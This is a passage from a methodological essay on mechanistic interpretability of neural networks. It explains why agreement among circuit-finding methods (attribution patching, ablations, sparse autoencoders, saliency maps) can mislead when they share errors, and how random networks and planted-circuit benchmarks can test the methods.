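Jonah Schupbach offers a different definition in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). On his account, a new method adds something if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. Its result should be likely if the claim is true and unlikely if the rival is. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, and they might have been alive. Looking at more pollen couldn't have tested this, but Brown also looked at particles of powdered glass and rock, and they jiggled too.

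Schupbach's definition is easier to apply to circuits. Analysts rarely know how often their methods go wrong, let alone how often they go wrong together, but they can often name something that might have caused errors in all of them. However, the definition protects only against rival explanations that somebody has thought of.

### What a shared artefact does to the evidence

Conditional independence is still useful for calculating what a shared error costs. Suppose that each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One positive result is then four times as likely if the claim is true. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying it by the odds before the result gives the odds after it. If $n$ independent methods all give positive results, the ratio is

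$$\frac{0.8^n}{0.2^n} = 4^n$$

so four methods give a ratio of 256.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared artefact that makes every method give a positive result whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise the methods work independently, as before. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^n}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^n}$$

| Methods, all positive | Ratio with independent errors | Probability of agreement if true | Probability of agreement if false | Ratio with a possible artefact |
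|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.820 | 0.280 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.676 | 0.136 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.561 | 0.107 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.469 | 0.101 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.197 | 0.100 | 2.0 |

With four methods, a 10 per cent chance of an artefact reduces the ratio from 256 to 4.6, and even a 1 per cent chance reduces it to 36.

The ratio peaks at three methods and then falls. Each method misses a true claim a fifth of the time, so ten properly working methods would all detect it only 11 per cent of the time. Perfect agreement among ten methods is therefore a reason to suspect the artefact. If the claim initially had a 50 per cent chance of being true, agreement among all ten raises the probability that the artefact is at work from 10 per cent to 67 per cent. With more methods, full agreement is increasingly likely to come from the artefact. The ratio then approaches 1, because the artefact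 produces the same results whether the claim is true or false.

Even if every method detected every true claim, the ratio couldn't exceed 10, because the top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below 0.1. More generally, if the chance of a shared artefact is $\varepsilon$, the ratio can't exceed $1/\varepsilon$. An analyst whose ten methods share a weakness would therefore do better to reduce that weakness than to add another method.

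### Gradient methods and the experiment they approximate

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component, so many studies use attribution patching, the faster gradient-based estimate mentioned in the last section. If $a$ is the activation, $\delta$ is the change that patching would make, and $M$ is the score that the analyst measures, the true effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \qquad\qquad \hat{\Delta} = M'(a) \times \delta$$

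The estimate assumes the score changes linearly with the activation. If $M(a) = a^2$ and patching raises the activation from 1 to 3, the true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. But the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is only $2 \times 2 = 4$. Every method that relies on the slope at that point will make the same mistake.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to a term that depends on how the slope itself changes:

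$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} M''(a) \times \delta^2$$

In the example, $M''$ is 2, so this term is 4 and accounts for the whole error. In a real network, the curvature comes mainly from how later components respond to the patch. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times greater than the curvature at the patched component, and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections that use only the component's own curvature therefore have the same problem as the original method. One that Zhang and Wang tried had errors above 750 per cent.

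They compared the estimates with real patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread between the true effects. On the naming task in GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. Adding the missing term moved it up to 12th. The added term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but more than doubled it in the other, where the patches were too large for the approximation.

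*AtP* (2024) identified two ways attribution patching can miss important components. A head's attention can be so firmly fixed on one word that a small change in its inputs has no effect, even though a large change would have one. A component's positive and negative effects can also cancel in the estimate.

How closely attribution patching's estimates match the results of real patching depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the methods in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter not significantly different from zero. For one type of change to the instructions in π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but real patching gave a negative one.

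Attribution patching estimates what activation patching would show, so a match between them shows that the estimate is good. The match doesn't give an analyst two independent results, and it can't show that patching those sentences was the right experiment.

### The same sentences, measure and ablation

Methods that don't use gradients can still share the rest of the experiment, including the output measure. Suppose one head raises the right name's score by 1 and another lowers the wrong name's score by 1. Both widen the gap between the scores by 1, so methods that measure only the gap can't distinguish the heads. If an analyst claims that both heads promote the right name, all of these methods will seem to support the claim. Only a measure that scores each name separately will reveal the mistake.

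Different ways of ablating a component are also more alike than they look. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a nearly identical false one and placed every ablation of a component on a single scale:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

Here $a$ is the component's activation on the original statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, $m$ the midpoint between them, and $v$ the value the analyst substitutes. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the information that distinguishes the two statements, and −1 replaces it with the opposite information.

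Take a neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and suppose its average over the whole data set is 3:

| Ablation | Value substituted | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | −0.5 |
| Value from the false statement | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Setting the neuron to zero here pushes it twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement would, so it does more than remove the information. An analyst who finds an effect with all three ablations has tested one intervention at three strengths, and if the ablations disagree, the difference in strength may be the only reason. This may help explain why, in Mahale's grid, the combination of ablation method and replacement sentences accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size.

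### States the network never produces

Patching mixes activations from two runs, and the network might never produce the mixture by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, under simple assumptions, patching must sometimes create such unnatural states. Suppose all natural activations are pairs of numbers inside a circle of radius 1, such as (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the 0.9 from the second pair into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from the centre. Several patching methods can create such states, and all of them might then activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

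The risk is greater when a method learns which part of an activation to patch. Consider two neurons. The first is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "Gary", but nothing later in the network reads it. The second would strongly affect the output, but it is always 0. Neither neuron carries the answer to the output. Now suppose a method learns to patch the average of the two, leaving the difference between them alone:

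| What the analyst patches into the Mary run from the Gary run | First neuron | Second neuron | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | |
| First neuron | −1 | 0 | No |
| Second neuron | 1 | 0 | No |
| Both neurons | −1 | 0 | No |
| Their average only | 0 | −1 | Yes |

The last intervention moves information from a neuron that the rest of the network doesn't use into one that is normally inactive, so it only appears to find where the network stores the name. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), another team disputed how common it is in practice.

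Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared each learned part with the whole activation that contains it. They proved that if an analyst divides an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-neuron example, patching only the difference between the neurons would set the second neuron to 1, which cancels the −1 in the last row.

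Such excesses are common. For example, patching one published direction for text sentiment scored 109.8 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, a popular method that uses training to find a part of the activation that makes the model give a chosen answer when patched. On a film review task, patching the part it found just before the output of a small Qwen model had three times the effect of patching the whole activation.

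They then changed only the training goal, so that the method was trained to match the effect of switching the whole input, with no reward for exceeding it. Most of the excess disappeared in 14 models, which is good evidence that the goal causes most of it. It also means an analyst shouldn't count two methods as independent if both search for the part with the largest effect, even if they search differently. Patching the whole activation is a useful check because it involves no training.

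### Backups that single ablations miss

Methods that test components one at a time cannot detect some causes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this by treating connections as inputs to logic gates. Suppose a component $B$ has two inputs. They form an AND gate if $B$ needs both, an OR gate if either is enough, and what the team calls an ADDER gate if their effects add up.

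An analyst can test the inputs by noising, which replaces one activation in a normal run with a corrupted one, or by denoising, which restores one activation in a corrupted run. The table shows what happens to $B$ when each input contributes 1.

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 to 0, so the test finds it | 0 to 0, so the test misses it |
| OR | 1 to 1, so the test misses it | 0 to 1, so the test finds it |
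| ADDER | 2 to 1, so the test finds it | 0 to 1, so the test finds it |

Most searches for circuits use noising, so they share a tendency to miss at least one input to an OR gate, which has the same structure as alternative causes in a configurational model. A gradient method finds neither input because it estimates the effect of each while the other is still active. A greedy search, which removes connections one by one, drops the first input it tests because the second is enough to produce the output. It then keeps the second because the output now depends on it, so the order of the search determines which input remains.

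Chen, Yang and colleagues ran three types of search in both directions on GPT-2 small and combined the results. On the naming task, the connections they classified as OR gates almost always came from components with the same function, as expected of backups. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a test of fit wouldn't have revealed the inputs that noising alone had missed. The gate labels are approximate because they depend on the two searches keeping similar numbers of connections, and because real components may not behave like pure gates.

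The backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit show how badly several methods can fail together. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers and their eight backups together from GPT-2 small, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The team then measured how well different methods could find the eight backups among 141 heads. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing scores 0.5.

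| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching averaged over several points (EAP-IG) | 0.581 |
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| The improved version from *AtP* | 0.665 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Conditional co-ablation, the team's own method, measures each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method wasn't just responding to any damage.

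Gong and colleagues also proved that greater precision wouldn't fix the other four methods. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation and gradient, and both can have zero effect when ablated alone. Any score that uses only this information must treat them alike, so adding more such methods can't help. A gradient version of conditional co-ablation scored 0.938, almost as well as the exact version. So whether a method uses gradients matters little for finding backups, compared with whether it measures the network after the main heads are removed.

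Researchers disagree about what the compensating components do in the undamaged network. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they aren't waiting to switch on. They are "counterweights" that always push against a stronger component, and ablating that component merely releases them. In their experiments, a component's contribution followed a straight line:

$$\text{contribution} = b + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the stronger component, $b$ is a constant and a negative $\gamma$ marks a counterweight. In the four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested had a slope that differed reliably from zero. On the naming task, seven of the ten heads that they could test in GPT-2 small fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

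Both accounts imply that single ablations can mislead. If $b$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component contributes nothing in the normal network, where $\lambda$ is 1, but contributes 2 once the dose falls to 0, without ever switching on or off. An analyst who ablates it alone will see no effect and may call it irrelevant. Ablations at several doses could separate the two accounts, since a dormant backup's contribution should stay flat and then jump, while a counterweight's should change steadily.

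### Labels from a single source

Methods can also inherit errors from the labels used to build or score them. Gong and colleagues count a head as a backup if Wang and colleagues labelled it as one in 2022, after disabling the name movers and seeing which heads took over. Conditional co-ablation does much the same thing, so scoring it against those labels probably favours it. An older measure that follows the original procedure even more closely scored higher, at 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't depend on the labels. They removed the name movers and held the heads their method had selected at their original outputs. Those heads then couldn't compensate, and the preference for the right name fell sharply.

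Researchers increasingly use language models to write or check labels, but a second model may miss the first one's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade other models. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was larger for some models from the same company. If one language model labels what a neuron responds to and a related model approves the label, they may agree because they make the same mistake.

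### Networks trained on the same data

One way to check an explanation is to look for the same mechanism in another network. But separately trained networks often have similar training text and architectures, so they may go wrong in the same way.

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes, though no comparable measurement exists for circuits. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since any two accurate models will agree on many right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Choosing networks from different companies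 therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but models with the right answer were often outvoted.

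Some of these shared errors may be faults in the tests. In an earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one of these questions, and 36 of them did so on six others. A mistake in the answer key would produce this pattern.

Shared wrong answers don't prove that networks share mechanisms. How much independence matters depends on the claim. Similar training data limit how far a match between two models supports the claim that language models in general solve the naming task with name mover heads. A match in another model is weak evidence for a claim about GPT-2 small alone, even if the training data differ, because the two models could solve the task differently.

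### Grouping methods by what they assume

An analyst can turn all this into a procedure. Start by writing down what each method assumes, including where its sentences, labels and replacement activations come from. Then group the methods that share an assumption that might be false. The groups depend on the claim, as a comparison of five methods from Gong and colleagues' study shows:

| Method | Uses gradients | Leaves the main heads in place |
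|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | No | Yes |
| Attribution patching | Yes | Yes |
| EAP-IG | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional co-ablation | No | No |
| Its gradient version | Yes | No |

Suppose the claim is that a head has little effect when ablated alone, and the worry is that gradients are misleading. Ablating the head directly is then a real check on the two gradient methods listed below it. But if the claim is that the head plays no part in the task, and the worry is that it is a backup, the first three methods belong in one group and can't check each other. All three methods might therefore support the first claim, while effectively none supports the second.

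The next step is to count groups rather than methods. In this example, four methods have the error rates used earlier, and each group has a separate 10 per cent chance of an artefact. If all four results are positive, the likelihood ratio is 4.6 when the methods form one group, 25 when they form two groups of two, and 74 when each forms its own group.

In practice, groups of methods overlap, because two methods can use the same sentences without both relying on gradients. It is then better to list the possible artefacts and ask which methods each would affect. If the same artefact would affect every method that supports the claim, their agreement is no evidence against that artefact being the cause. This checklist applies Schupbach's idea. Methods that test the same network will always have something in common, so the aim is to cover the artefacts most likely to matter.

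Finally, the analyst should add the method most likely to disagree if the claim is false. For example, suppose a claim has passed several tests and the most plausible remaining rival is a gradient artefact:

| Candidate method | Chance of a positive result if the claim is true | Chance if the artefact explains the agreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another gradient method | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
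| An exact ablation | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |

The exact ablation provides stronger evidence, although it is more likely to miss a true claim. For a method to be useful, how often it disagrees has to depend on whether the claim is true. A method that gives random answers would disagree often, but its ratio would be 1.

One independent method can outweigh many that may share an artefact. Suppose nine gradient methods support a claim and have a 10 per cent chance of a shared artefact, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2. If an independent method with the usual error rates also supports the claim, the ratio rises to 8.8. If that method gives a negative result, the ratio falls to 0.55, so the combined evidence counts slightly against the claim even though nine of the ten methods support it.

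### When related methods disagree

Closely related methods usually agree with each other, whether the claim they test is true or false. If two methods agree 95 per cent of the time in both cases, their agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. Disagreement is rarer and has fewer possible causes, because nothing the methods share can explain it.

Attribution patching and activation patching can use the same sentences, the same replacement activations and the same measure. When they gave unrelated results in π0.5, the likely cause was the one thing that differed, attribution patching's straight-line approximation. If an activation patching study and a study of hand-built neurons disagreed, the analyst would have many more possible causes to check, from the choice of sentences to the definition of a part.

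This sort of disagreement is primarily evidence about the methods, and only indirectly about the claim. It can also reveal how the network works. If noising finds a connection that denoising misses, the connection probably belongs to an AND gate, and the reverse pattern suggests an OR gate.

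## Testing agreement against known mechanisms and random networks

To judge how strongly agreement between methods supports a claim, an analyst needs to know how often the methods agree on true claims and how often they agree on false ones. Analysts can't measure either rate on GPT-2, because nobody knows for certain which claims about it are true. Social scientists measure such rates for causal models by simulating data from known causes, and researchers can do something similar with networks.

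Researchers can run the methods on a network that has learned nothing, where any claim about a learned mechanism is false. They can also run them on a network with a known mechanism built in. Finally, they can test the original network with new sentences and new interventions, which can expose a wrong explanation even when nobody knows the right one.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

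In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over all the words in each sentence, then used two common methods to look for signs that the network distinguished positive reviews from negative ones.

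The first method was correlation analysis. The team reduced each layer's activations to their principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and checked whether each component correlated with the reviews' labels. Several did, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The second method was probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. The probe did better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

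Both methods therefore gave positive results for a network with no learned mechanism for judging reviews. Some of the correlations may be flukes, since about one in twenty unrelated components will pass a 5 per cent test. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a sentence with "awful" produces different numbers from one with "wonderful". The probe can learn from the labels which patterns go with which kind of review.

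So the methods' agreement is good evidence that someone can read sentiment from the random network's activations, which is true. But it is no evidence that the network has learned to work out sentiment. That claim is false, and it is usually the one that matters for a mechanistic explanation.

### Using random networks as a test

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing every finding with what the same method finds in random copies of the network. The analyst chooses a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ copies with random weights. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of copy $b$, then

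$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[T_b \geq T]}{B + 1}$$

The sum is the number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network. With 20 copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. If one copy scores that high, $p$ rises to 2/21, or 9.5 per cent, and the finding is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

The team repeated the sentiment experiment using the trained version of BERT, 20 random copies of it and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, though those on later layers came closer. This shows that doing better than guessing was poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. It doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because a test with only 20 copies could easily miss a real difference.

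Some results do pass the test. In a second experiment, the probes had to identify each word's part of speech. The trained network's middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

An analyst can also use the agreement between methods as the score. Suppose two methods find circuits in a trained network that share 60 per cent of their connections, and the analyst runs both methods on 39 random copies. If no copy produces as much overlap, $p$ is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. If ten copies do, $p$ is 11/40, or 27.5 per cent, and the overlap is weak evidence of anything the network learned, since both methods might just favour connections near the output. Faithfulness would be a bad score here, because a random network has almost no preference for the right name and its formula would divide by a number close to zero.

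Mahale drew the random sets of connections from the trained GPT-2, so comparing against them could show only whether the methods agree more than they would by chance. Running the methods on random networks shows whether the methods agree because of what the trained network learned.

If methods agree just as much on random networks, the analyst should disregard their agreement about the trained one. If they agree much less, the analyst has ruled out only explanations of the agreement that don't depend on training. Methods that all miss GPT-2's backup heads could still pass this test, since a random network has no backup heads. Méloux and colleagues accept that avoiding dead salmons is "a very low bar".

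### Good scores from random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of "features", using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

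There are too many features for people to inspect, so researchers score them automatically. They give a language model passages that activate a feature, and it writes a description of the feature. They then give it passages with some words marked, and it uses the description to predict whether those words activated the feature. If its predictions are usually correct, the feature gets a high score.

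Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations about equally well in many cases. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions, so someone who checked only a small model could have wrongly concluded that the scores were reliable.

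The team also ran a control in which every word got new random numbers each time it appeared. Features from this control scored close to chance, which suggests that the scores depend largely on the network representing a word the same way each time. A network can do this without training, so a description such as "the word *river*" may accurately describe a feature of a random network.

A different measure, entropy, did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used it to calculate how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was usually lower and didn't rise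 in this way.

Heap and colleagues show that a feature from a sparse autoencoder can have both a good description score and a good reconstruction score even when the network has learned nothing. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

### The same problem with saliency maps

Researchers found this problem in image networks years earlier. A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of making these maps. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked whether the map changed. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers, and compared its maps with those of a network trained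 on the correct labels.

Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it inherits the faults of guided backpropagation. The agreement between the two failing methods is therefore not independent support for either.

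The result also depends on how the analyst measures agreement. For two other methods, the maps from randomised networks still looked like the originals, and the ranking of pixels by size of influence stayed similar. But when the team considered whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

The choice of task can also affect whether a method passes the random-network check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed these tests, highlighting the relevant object in trained networks and producing visibly different maps for random ones. When a picture has a single object, a map of its edges may look right whether or not the network has learned anything. A method that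 fails on one task may therefore work on another, so analysts should run the check on the task they want to explain.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Random networks can reveal a method's false positives, but researchers need networks with known mechanisms to measure how often the method finds a mechanism that is there.

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to write a program and convert it into a network. Tracr does this for programs in a small language designed to match the operations of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Miller and colleagues used networks of this kind to test how ablation choices affect circuit searches. The mechanism is certain, but most of the weights and activations in these networks are unusual in being zero. The networks also never store several features in the same set of neurons, whereas trained networks often do.

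In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more ordinary networks to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to particular heads or MLPs. During training, they replaced the activations of those parts on one input with their activations on another, made the matching change in the program, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's.

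That isn't enough to keep the rest of the network out of the computation. Suppose the program calculates $3x + 2$, and the network adds up the outputs of three parts:

| Part | Output | Assigned to the program? |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3x + 2$ | Yes |
| B | $x$ | No |
| C | $-x$ | No |

The total is always right because B and C cancel. Patching A from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives $17 + 1 - 1 = 17$, which matches the program's output. But patching B in the same way gives $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$ when the answer should still be 5. So B affects the output even though the supposed circuit doesn't include it. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they patched an unassigned part, and trained until the networks passed both kinds of test every time on validation data.

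Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the naming task.

### How well the search methods recover planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues tried five search methods on 16 of the planted networks. ACDC, a greedy search that patches connections one at a time, did best overall, although EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses training to choose which components to keep. Earlier researchers had found no significant difference between the two, but they had compared them on a few tasks, mostly using circuits that people had found by hand as the answer key.

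No method was best everywhere. On one network, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC. These results count against Hudson's advice to rely on a single method known to be good, at least until researchers can tell in advance where each method fails.

ACDC and EAP-IG would be a good pair for testing agreement, because ACDC measures effects by patching and EAP-IG estimates them from gradients. But Gupta and colleagues scored each method separately. They did not report whether connections that several methods found were more likely to be correct, which is the most important result for robustness analysis.

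It would be easy to calculate from the same networks. Suppose a network has 100 connections, 10 of which belong to the planted circuit. Three methods each find 8 of the 10 and wrongly include 9 of the other 90. If their errors are independent, the expected numbers are:

| Methods that select a connection | In the circuit | Not in the circuit | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |
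| Two | 3.8 | 2.4 | 61% |
| One | 1.0 | 21.9 | 4% |
| None | 0.1 | 65.6 | 0.1% |

If the methods instead always make the same errors, all three select the same 17 connections and only 8 of those, or 47 per cent, are correct, which is no better than one method alone. The share of unanimous choices that are correct would therefore show how independent the methods are. A share near 98 per cent would justify trusting their agreement on similar networks, while one near 47 per cent would mean the second and third methods add nothing.

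Even if the methods' errors were independent, requiring all the methods to agree would miss about half the circuit. An analyst who wants a complete explanation might therefore accept connections that two methods select and then test each one individually.

### A benchmark on ordinary networks

Few of the networks that people care about have a known circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on ordinary language models. Its tasks are the naming task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Researchers search for circuits using public data, then submit them for scoring on a private test set. For the naming task, the private sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public ones, which makes it harder to do well by overfitting.

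The benchmark uses a version of faithfulness that also takes account of what remains when everything is ablated:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the right answer over the answer that would be right for a matching, altered question. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit's preference is as strong as the full network's.

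To avoid choosing one circuit size, the benchmark scores circuits that keep between 0.1 per cent and all of the network. If $k$ is the proportion kept, the two main scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the average gap from the full network, so 0 is best. If every circuit had a preference 1.3 times as strong as the full network's, CPR would be 1.3 and CMD would be 0.3.

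A circuit with a high CPR can therefore behave quite differently from the network. A method can raise its CPR by leaving out components that push against the right answer, even though those components are part of how the network works. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the whole algorithm.

### Combining methods

In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to compete on this benchmark. In one entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to combine three gradient-based methods that each score every connection. They tried keeping the lowest score from any method, which roughly means requiring all the methods to agree. They also tried the highest score and two kinds of average, and found that the plain average worked best.

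They also used edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. On the private test set, these were the average scores over GPT-2 on the naming task and a small Qwen model on naming and multiple-choice questions:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, the best single method | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 1.59 | 0.04 |
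| Edge pruning, starting from EAP-IG's scores | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging three closely related methods improved neither measure. Adding a different kind of method, edge pruning, raised CPR by 15 per cent over the best single method but left CMD the same. This is roughly what one would expect if the gradient methods share most of their errors. However, edge pruning alone accounts for much of the gain, and it isn't fully independent of them because it started from EAP-IG's scores.

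The plain average also beat the strictest rule, though Mondorf and colleagues don't give the margin. One possible reason is that the strictest rule throws out any important connection that only one method can detect. Averaging lets a strong result from one method make up for weak results from the rest.

### Keeping only stable connections

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, a separate paper with the same main title, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement between samples of sentences by calculating EAP-IG scores on ten resampled versions of the data. In GPT-2 on the naming task, 9.1 per cent of connections helped the right answer in some samples and hurt it in others. The team kept only connections whose average effect was clearly positive or negative.

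On the validation data, this filter improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task but made CMD worse in four. For GPT-2 on the naming task, CPR rose from 2.93 to 3.19, while CMD rose from 0.04 to 0.10. Selecting stable connections made the circuit better at the task but less like the network, presumably because some unstable connections are part of how the network works. For example, a connection might help with one sentence pattern and hurt with another.

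The improvement in CPR was also less consistent on new data. On the public test set, the filter combined with a better way of assembling the circuit beat the standard method in four of the six cases.

Anyone copying the filter should look at how it defines "clearly". It uses the interval

$$\mu \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of a connection's scores over $\tau$ resamples. This interval gets narrower as the analyst adds resamples, even if the original data stay the same. With enough resamples, almost any connection would count as stable. The standard deviation of the resampled scores already measures how much the estimate might vary, so dividing it again makes the filter too lenient.

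### Why a better score may not mean a truer circuit

CPR and CMD both measure what a circuit does when it runs alone, so two different circuits can do equally well on them. The benchmark includes one test with a known answer, a network with a planted circuit for the naming task. There the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above one outside it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report it alongside the other results:

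| Method | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD for GPT-2 on the naming task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching, values from another sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

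All five methods are much better than chance at finding the planted circuit. But three tie for the best CMD, and those three include both the best and the worst of the five at recovering the circuit. Attribution patching with average values has a poor CMD but the second-best recovery. Faithfulness on GPT-2 would therefore have been a bad basis for choosing a method for the planted network.

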